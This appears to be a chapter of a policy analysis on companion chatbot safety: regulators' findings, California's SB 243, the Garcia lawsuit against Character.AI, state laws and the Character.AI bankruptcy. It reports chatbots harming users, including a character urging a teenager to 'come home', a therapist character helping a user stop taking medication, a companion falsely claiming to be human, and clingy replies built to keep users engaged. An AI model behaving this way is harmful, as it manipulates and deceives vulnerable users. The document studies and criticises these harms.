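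Character.AI was right to measure precision and recall. It also tracked how often harmful content occurred on the service, but eSafety published none of the figures, so readers can't tell whether the results were good. Chai said that its systems often give only a yes or no, so it had no standard confidence score. A firm could still count such a system's mistakes by having staff decide which of 500 messages show a crisis, then counting how often the classifier's answers differ from theirs.

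Compelled answers also go out of date. eSafety published its untested findings in March 2026, about five months after the period they covered, which is a long time for a service that updates its models often.

### Chai's promises and its later answers

Chai is the only one of the four firms for which this reference has both a detailed public framework and answers the firm was compelled to give, so some of its 2023 commitments can be compared with its account of July to September 2025.

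| Framework, 2023 | Answer to eSafety, 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Test new characters on thousands of stored conversations and discard unsafe ones | Removed characters from the public feed and default search if a classifier found them unsuitable for children | Changed; unclear whether Chai still ran the test |
| Retrain often on recent conversations | Fine-tuned on users' conversations after removing harmful content | Kept, with a filter |
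| Feed users' ratings into a reward model | Used a reward model to steer replies away from prohibited material | Cannot compare; the answer does not cover ratings |
| Measure the share of unsafe words | Tracked how often users were in conversations on prohibited topics | Changed |
| Resist adversarial attacks, with no procedure for testing this | Red-teamed models before release and regularly afterwards | Procedure added |
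| Block unsafe images of characters | Did not let users upload images to chats | Cannot compare; these are different images |
| Log every exchange and review some | Had 6.5 safety staff and confirmed 540 user reports | Cannot compare; the answer does not cover routine reviews |

Most of the comparable changes are improvements. However, hiding a character is weaker than discarding it, because someone with a link may still be able to reach it. Hiding may be reasonable for a character on an adult service that is merely unsuitable for children, but not for one that encourages suicide.

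Chai's promise of traceability has become harder to assess because, by 2025, an outside partner hosted one of Chai's own models and ran its safety checks. Chai may still have logged conversations with that model, but it had given the partner some of the control that the framework described.

eSafety asked firms about frameworks beyond those on its list and recorded none, so Chai apparently did not count its own. Chai had once used that document to support the claim that its model was safe to deploy. It may have stopped using the document within two and a half years, without any public notice to users.

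### Who else could check

The US Federal Trade Commission can demand similar answers from American firms. Its September 2025 inquiry into how companies' chatbots affect children covers seven firms, including Character.AI and OpenAI, according to Fortune. The commission can ask for internal records that no outside tester would see, but the public learns only what the commission decides to release.

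Outside researchers can test a public product without the firm's permission and can publish their findings quickly. Hengesbach and Winters needed only a free account and a search box to find therapist characters that broke Character.AI's rules. But researchers can't see how often a failure occurs among real users, which filter missed it, or whether the firm knew. A firm may also fix only the particular sentence a researcher reported, without fixing the underlying problem.

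Courts can force a firm to hand over internal documents when someone sues. For instance, the unredacted version of Kentucky's lawsuit contains a user's complaint to Character.AI's help centre, which the public would not otherwise have seen. However, this process usually starts after someone has suffered harm, and a settlement can end it. A coalition of trade groups including TechNet, which represents technology companies, opposed letting users sue under California's SB 243, arguing that such lawsuits "heavily incentivize non-public settlements" and that the state's attorney general should enforce the law instead.

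An independent auditor could inspect a firm regularly, before anyone sued. Some firms might volunteer for audits, but Robbie Torney told a Senate committee on behalf of Common Sense Media that "voluntary industry commitments" would not solve the problem (*Testimony of Robbie Torney*, 2025). California nearly made audits compulsory.

### The audits that California dropped

The July 2025 draft of SB 243 required regular audits by an independent third party. It also required yearly counts of suicidal users and of chatbots that raised the subject of suicide, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025) explains. The law that the governor signed in October includes neither the audits nor these counts.

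| | Draft, July 2025 | Law, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly count | Times the operator detected suicidal thoughts in users, and times a chatbot brought up suicide | Times the operator issued a crisis referral |
| Yearly description | None | Protocols for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts, and for prohibiting replies about suicide |
| Independent audit | Regular, with a free public summary | None |
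| Crisis protocol on the operator's website | Yes | Yes |
| Steps against features that encourage more use | Yes | None |

The trade groups argued that audits and reports would add significant costs for general-purpose models without making users much safer. The committee's analyst replied that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already detected suicidal users and presumably counted them. The analyst also wrote that audits would keep companies from being the ones to evaluate their own work.

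The analyst was right about the large companies, but audits could be a burden for a firm like Nomi, which has seven staff. Legislators could have required audits only for services above a certain number of users. They could also have required more of each audit. The draft had auditors check compliance with the bill, so an auditor might have confirmed that a protocol existed and that notices appeared without measuring how many suicidal users the service failed to detect.

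Operators' first yearly reports to California's Office of Suicide Prevention are due from 1 July 2027 and will cover 2026. The office must post the data on its website. The California Department of Public Health (2025) plans to use the data for policy recommendations.

A count of referrals reveals very little by itself. Suppose two services each have 10,000 conversations a year with someone in crisis (all numbers here are invented):

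| | Service A | Service B |
|---|---|---|
| Crises detected | 9,000 | 3,000 |
| False alarms | 11,000 | 17,000 |
| Referrals reported to the state | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Crises missed | 1,000 | 7,000 |

The two reports would contain the same number, although Service B missed seven times as many people. The reports also won't include the number of users, their ages, or how many people received several notices. The law doesn't make clear whether an operator should count only users in California. If referrals doubled from one year to the next, the service might have improved its classifier, gained users, or added a common phrase to its blocklist.

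The law allows the report to include only the listed information, so firms can't use it to fill these gaps. A firm that wanted to disclose how many crises it missed would have to do so elsewhere.

The draft's count of cases in which a chatbot brought up suicide would have been more informative, because it measured the chatbot's behaviour rather than the user's. But an operator that never checked its models' replies could have reported zero, while one that checked carefully would have reported thousands. Any count of detected problems favours firms that don't look for them, unless someone also tests how well firms detect them.

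A later bill, the California Legislature's *AB 1988*, would also require operators to report yearly on how they use pauses that interrupt a crisis conversation. These reports would show how often services step in, but still not how often they fail to.

### Figures that would make a safety claim testable

The most important missing figure is the share of crises that a service fails to detect, which is hard to measure. In the earlier example, the classifier missed 50 people at risk among the roughly 989,000 conversations it did not flag. Staff who read 10,000 of these at random would find half a case on average, and they would have to read nearly 200,000 to find ten.

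A firm could estimate how many conversations its classifier misses by reviewing those that scored just below the threshold, where most misses are likely to be, and by testing the classifier on conversations written by clinicians. Neither method is perfect, because a message the classifier completely misunderstood may score far below the threshold, and real users may express themselves differently from the test cases. But an estimate with a published method would be far more useful than a count of referrals.

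With the date and the model version attached, these figures would let an outsider test most of what companion firms claim:

- the share of crisis messages that the service missed, and how the firm chose and judged the sample
- the share of crisis alerts that were false alarms
- the share of harmful replies in the same test at the 10th and the 100th message
- the share of conversations, rather than models, that each filter covers
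- the share of minors that the age check identified, and the share of adults it wrongly restricted
- missed crises, referrals and confirmed harmful replies for each age group
- the typical time between a user's report and the firm's action

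## What has made firms adopt safeguards?

Companion chatbot firms have often added safeguards soon after a death, a lawsuit or a regulator's order. The timing alone doesn't prove causation, because a firm may have started work on a safeguard months before the lawsuit that seems to explain it. The link is much clearer when a regulator demanded the change or the firm gave its reasons.

Replika's changes in 2023 are the clearest case, because they followed an order from Italy's data protection authority. Chai's chief executive presented the company's crisis message of the same year as a response to the death in Belgium. Character.AI has a longer record, and the causes are harder to separate.

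### Character.AI from 2024 to 2026

| Date of the safeguard | What had just happened | What Character.AI did | Evidence of a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Megan Garcia sued over her son's death | Announced measures against sexual chats with minors on the same day | Timing only |
| December 2024 | Two Texas families sued | Described a separate model for minors and promised parental controls | Timing only |
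| March 2025 | Several states were investigating | Launched "parental insights" | Timing only; the company had promised parental controls in December |
| September 2025 | Disney sent a legal demand | Removed the characters Disney had flagged | Documented |
| October and November 2025 | A federal inquiry, a new California law, an Australian legal notice and a proposed federal ban | Ended open-ended chat for minors and added age checks | Partly documented; the company cited feedback from regulators, safety experts and parents |
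| Early 2026 | Australia's new codes were about to take effect | Extended the age checks and the ban to Australia | Timing only |
| December 2026 | State attorneys general objected to the sale of users' chats | Said that no under-18 accounts would go to the buyer | Timing only, but the states had asked for this |

Garcia's lawsuit, in the first row, may have determined when Character.AI announced its changes without being the reason for all of them. The company had probably started work before she sued, since new filters can't be built and tested in a day. It may also have expected the suit, because her son had died eight months earlier.

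Garcia's suit also led to pressure from governments. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office says in *AG Campbell Seeks Consumer Protections In Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) that investigations by Massachusetts and several other states followed the suit.

Disney got the fastest documented result with a copyright claim. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reports that Disney sent Character.AI a letter demanding that it stop using Disney characters without permission. The letter also cited a report by two child-safety groups that had found "grooming and sexual exploitation" by chatbots on the platform. Character.AI then confirmed that it had removed the characters, according to the fan site Chip and Company. The removal protected Disney's brand better than it protected children, who could still talk to invented characters running on the same model.

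The ban on open-ended chat followed so many events within two months that outsiders can't tell which mattered most. New laws can't fully explain it, because California's SB 243, signed about two weeks before the announcement, would have let minors keep chatting, with break reminders and limits on sexual material. The company may have been more worried about the lawsuits. It was also losing money every month, and teenagers presumably bought fewer subscriptions than adults, so giving them up may have cost it relatively little.

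Public pressure did not always work. In January 2026, Hengesbach and Winters found popular therapist characters on Character.AI, even though its rules already forbade characters that give medical advice. Pennsylvania sued over a supposed psychiatrist in May, and in October the attorneys general were still asking for any buyer to remove such characters.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Garcia sued the company, its two founders and Google in federal court in Florida. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, had downloaded the app in April 2023 and talked mainly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, according to Legal Newsline. She alleged that he became increasingly isolated from reality while having sexualised conversations with one of these characters. The Associated Press (2026) describes screenshots in which the character told him shortly before his death that it loved him and urged him to "come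 home to me as soon as possible".

The screenshots are evidence of what the character wrote, but the allegation that the conversations caused his death was still unproven. His parents had hired a therapist for his mental health, so a trial would have had to separate the chatbot's effect from that of his other troubles.

Suits like Garcia's usually combine several legal theories, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. Product liability covers defective design and failure to warn, while negligence covers a failure to take reasonable care. Character.AI asked the judge to dismiss the whole case on First Amendment free-speech grounds. *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, a commentary from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes the company's two main arguments. The first was that courts had consistently dismissed claims of this kind over allegedly harmful speech, including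 speech said to have caused a minor's suicide. The second was that a win for Garcia would violate users' right to receive the chatbots' speech, partly because she wanted a court order that would fundamentally change how the chatbots worked.

On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025) reports that she dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress but kept the claims for wrongful death and deceptive trade practices. She wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbots' output is speech "at this stage". But she let the company rely on its users' right to receive that output, according to the Free Speech Center at Middle Tennessee State University. Google remained a defendant because of its alleged role in developing the technology.

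The judge also treated the app as a product for some claims. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product?* explains that product liability applies if the defect arises from the app's design rather than from ideas or expressions within it. Under this rule, a user could not bring a product claim over a character's argument that love is worth dying for, but she might have one if the app had let her sign up at 14 without checking her age, or had no way to respond when she mentioned suicide.

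The ruling gives firms a reason to add safeguards, because a missing one may count as a design defect. But design is hard to separate from expression in a language model. Training a reward model to favour clingy replies is a design decision, but users see only the resulting text. A court would have to decide whether a reply such as "I get so lonely when you leave" is expression or a design defect.

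Free-speech advocates criticised the decision. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* calls the judge's First Amendment analysis cursory and argues that the amendment has barred similar claims against other media for decades. The Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* finds it strange that the company could invoke its users' rights when it was not a listener itself and apparently did not claim to be the publisher. These objections have some force, since a novel that encouraged suicide would have strong constitutional protection. Unlike a novel, however, a chatbot can answer a particular user, remember what he said last week and ask him to come home.

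Conway decided only whether the case could continue. At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so she did not find that the app was defective or caused the death. Character.AI had no automatic right to an immediate appeal, and the case settled before a higher court could review the ruling. Other courts may follow it but don't have to.

On 7 January 2026 the parties announced a settlement, which Nolan (2026), in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, describes as an agreement "in principle" covering several families. ABC 17 News reports that the defendants also settled four other cases, in New York, Colorado and Texas. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the Florida court dismissed Garcia's case but gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or show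 good cause to reopen it. In late February the settlement was still pending, and an Orlando law firm was claiming a share of the fees, a dispute listed in Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*. Jones dates the final dismissal to October.

The parties did not release the terms when they announced the settlement, so outsiders couldn't tell whether Character.AI had promised any particular safeguard. About a week later, the company and the families' lawyers issued a joint statement about continuing to work together on youth safety, but it was too general to enforce. The ban on open-ended chat came ten weeks before the settlement, so the final deal can't have caused it, though the ban may have made an agreement easier to reach.

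### Kentucky's lawsuit

Kentucky's attorney general sued Character Technologies in January 2026, the day after the families' settlement became public. The state alleges that the company failed to protect minors from sexual content and encouragement of self-harm. It also alleges that the company collected personal information from children under 13 without verifiable parental consent, used minors' personal and emotional disclosures to improve its model, and concealed this use.

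The company discloses that it trains its models on users' chats. That doesn't establish that the data included chats from children under 13, whom the company's policy did not allow on the service.

Much may depend on what Character.AI knew about its users' ages. The federal law on children's privacy requires parental consent if a service is directed at children under 13 or the operator actually knows that a user is under 13. Character.AI can argue that younger children got in by lying about their birthdates. Kentucky can reply that some of them probably told a character how old they were, on a service that scanned users' messages for other purposes. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office mentions children's cartoon characters on the platform, which would support an argument that the platform appealed to young children. The company's records of its training data sources could settle some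 of these points, but no court has yet made findings on them.

### What twelve states require

State legislatures have moved faster than private lawsuits, which take years and may end without a ruling. By September 2026, twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were in effect, and those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington are due to take effect in 2027. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares their main requirements.

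| | What the laws have in common | Main differences |
|---|---|---|
| Products covered | AI systems that hold continuing conversations with users | Most require human-like features and a lasting relationship; five states cover any bot that simulates human conversation |
| AI disclosure | All twelve require a clear notice that the user is talking to an AI | Some require it once, others repeatedly; Washington bars bots from claiming to any user that they are human |
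| Crisis protocol | All twelve require services to detect suicidal users and refer them to help | Colorado, Georgia and Oregon also require escalation in repeated or severe cases |
| Minors | Ten states add protections, usually against sexual content and emotional manipulation | New York and Rhode Island do not; Colorado and Georgia require some firms to estimate ages |
| Private lawsuits | No common rule | California lets injured users sue; New York leaves enforcement to its attorney general |

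The five states with the broader definition are Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska. Their laws probably cover a general assistant such as ChatGPT, even if no one considers it a companion. All the states except Hawaii exempt bots for business or other narrow uses.

From 2027, Washington's disclosure rule will require Nomi's maker to prevent its companions from claiming to be human to users in Washington, even adults. Several other states have the same rule only for minors. Washington's rule would have a visible effect, because in the November 2026 chats that Phillips published, a Nomi companion wrote that it definitely thought it was human.

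The escalation rules address one of the largest gaps in firms' crisis protocols, which mostly stop after a helpline referral. Oregon requires providers to use "clinical best practices and expertise" to decide what the chatbot should do next if a user is still suicidal after getting crisis resources. Tobey and colleagues find only one other reference to clinical practice, Hawaii's requirement for "evidence-based methods" of measuring suicidal thoughts. But California's law contains the same phrase.

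Most of these laws protect minors only if the provider knew, or should have known, that the user was underage. Colorado and Georgia also require firms to estimate users' ages by "commercially reasonable" methods, though Georgia requires this only where it is proportionate to the risk of sexually explicit features.

Connecticut's law may be the strictest. It forbids firms from offering a companion chatbot to minors if it is reasonably foreseeable that the bot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. Almost any language model is capable of a harmful reply if someone talks to it for long enough, and firms know this. Read literally, the law could therefore ban companion chatbots for minors. A court might instead consider how likely the harm was, which would make the rule closer to a duty of reasonable care.

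SB 243 lets an injured user sue for her actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The fixed sum makes a claim possible even when she can't prove a financial loss, as might happen with a missing notice. In New York, she can only complain to the attorney general, whose office may not act.

### Australia, China and the European Union

Australia's codes for age-restricted material began to apply to companion chatbots on 9 March 2026. Industry bodies drafted them and eSafety registered them, which made them enforceable. Because the strictest duties apply only to the riskiest functions, a firm can reduce its obligations by removing a risky feature.

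Under Chinese rules in force since 15 July 2026, AI services may not "excessively cater to users", induce emotional dependence or damage users' real relationships. TechRadar's *‘Being heard and accepted, even by a machine, can be meaningful’* adds that the rules restrict romantic relationships between AI and children, and that companion services will have to undergo safety evaluations. The rules target a serious risk, but regulators will find it hard to decide when a friendly reply becomes excessive catering.

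The European Union's AI Act requires less. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required providers to design AI systems so that people know they are interacting with an AI, unless this is obvious from the context. Most users of companion chatbots already know this. A separate article prohibits manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm. It could apply to some companion apps, but a regulator would have to prove both the manipulation and the harm.

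If a companion chatbot answered a goodnight message with "Already? I get so lonely when you leave," the EU's disclosure rule would not cover the reply. Neither would Australia's codes, which concern material such as pornography and self-harm. China's rule might prohibit the reply for users of any age. Several American states might prohibit it for a 15-year-old user, but probably not for a 25-year-old.

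### A duty of care or a list of features

Reformers disagree mainly about how much a law should spell out. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to impose a duty of care on chatbot developers, which would require them to take precautions against reasonably foreseeable harms to minors, test their products for these harms and publish the results. The group argues that no federal law specifically requires such tests and that firms can quietly abandon voluntary promises. By its account, large AI companies have kept only half of the general safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023. It also cites leaked documents about Meta's work on chatbots that start conversations themselves, which was meant to "improve re-engagement and user retention".

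Ambrose, who proposed the child flag, prefers specific measures, such as standards for AI that offers licensed professional services. She objects to mandatory time limits and warning labels, and to laws that rely on vague definitions of harm. She sees some merit in the CHATBOT Act, a federal bill from April 2026 that would let parents set time limits and turn off rewards and notifications. State legislators had introduced nearly 100 chatbot bills by August 2026, and she warns that differing state laws would complicate compliance without protecting children well.

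A list of required features is easier to follow and check than a duty of care. A tester can see within minutes whether a helpline notice appears. But a firm can comply with every item and still cause harm that legislators did not foresee. None of the common state requirements clearly covers the therapist character that gradually shifted to helping a user stop taking Prozac. Laws against posing as a professional cover the character's false licence, but they would not cover the same advice from an ordinary boyfriend character. A duty of care would cover the advice from either character, as long as the law protected adults as well as minors.

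The weakness of a duty of care is that firms may not learn what it requires until a court rules. Garcia's case ran for two years and ended without a decision on what precautions a careful company would have taken. Judges also assess harm in hindsight, when the warning signs seem more obvious than they did among vast numbers of ordinary conversations.

The two approaches work better together. A law could require a few measures that are cheap and easy to check, such as a truthful answer when a user sincerely asks whether the character is human. It could also require firms to test for other foreseeable harms and publish the results. Courts would then have a standard for judging a firm's conduct, and outsiders could find problems before anyone was injured. Connecticut's rule is less suitable because testing can't produce a model that is incapable of harm.

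### Small firms and firms that leave

Fixed costs are much harder on small services. Suppose legal advice, testing and reporting cost $150,000 a year (an invented figure). A service with 20 million users would pay less than one cent per user. Seewa AI, the one-man service with nearly 400 users, would pay at least $375 per user and would almost certainly close or ignore the law.

Small developers' limited resources are a good argument against requiring a yearly independent audit from every developer, but not against basic safeguards. Nomi's maker, with seven staff, gave every companion a hidden instruction to reject encouragement of self-harm. Small firms can also use other companies' classifiers and age checks. An app with few customers can be as dangerous to a lonely teenager as one with many. If a developer cannot afford any check on what its characters say, it is reasonable to conclude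 that it should not offer them to the public.

Baker McKenzie advises firms to build compliance into their chatbots from the start because waiting for a lawsuit is likely to cost more. As a law firm, it has an interest in giving this advice, but the advice is probably right for large companies. It is less convincing for a lone developer abroad whom nobody is likely to sue.

Some firms respond to regulation by leaving, as Chub AI did in Australia. Chub AI had no checks on its models' replies, and regulators should not weaken a basic requirement to keep a firm that won't meet it, even though adults lose a service they chose. A stronger objection to strict rules is that users may move to a less safe service. Regulators could reduce this risk by acting against app stores and payment companies that serve the worst apps, since a developer in another country still needs a way to reach users and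 collect money.

### When the defendant is bankrupt

Character.AI's bankruptcy might suggest that lawsuits can destroy a companion firm. In a court filing, the company blamed "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", along with high costs (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware*, 2026). Its chief executive also cited "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds" (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, 2026).

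Bot Mutiny relays figures that 404 Media took from the chief executive's declaration. From January to August 2026, Character.AI spent $56.1 million on computing, or about $7 million a month, while its revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million a month. Legal costs may have hastened the bankruptcy, but the company would have lost money even with no lawsuits and no employees.

The families and states with claims against the company now have to compete with its other creditors. The company owed more than $50 million when it filed for bankruptcy, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. If the court approves the two winning bids, they will bring in $44.7 million in cash, which is less than the debt even before bankruptcy costs. The company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month in August. At that rate, it would lose more than $20 million between the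 filing and the end of December, when the sales are expected to close.

Bankruptcy usually halts private lawsuits against the company. A state can continue a case that enforces its safety or consumer laws, and can still win an order requiring the company to change its behavior, but it can't simply collect a money judgment. Such an order has little effect if the company no longer runs the platform. The sale terms would also free the buyer from liability for earlier conversations.

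*Disney Wants Character.AI's Tech Without Its Lawsuits* (Park, 2026) summarises a Wired report that Disney asked Character.AI to file for bankruptcy so that Disney could acquire its safety technology and other intellectual property without the legal claims. If the report is accurate, the safeguards Character.AI built under legal pressure became an asset another firm could buy, and the sale would leave the people whose lawsuits helped produce them with claims against a company with few assets.

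Liability can still influence firms that have money to lose, which is why Conway's decision to keep Google in the Garcia case mattered so much. Google could pay a large judgment whatever happened to Character.AI. If courts hold investors and technology partners responsible for helping to build a dangerous product, those companies have a reason to ask about safeguards before they sign a deal. Lawmakers could also require larger companion services to carry insurance so that injured users could collect compensation. Insurers would want to know how often a service failed to recognize that a user was suicidal, and might charge more if the firm couldn't tell them.
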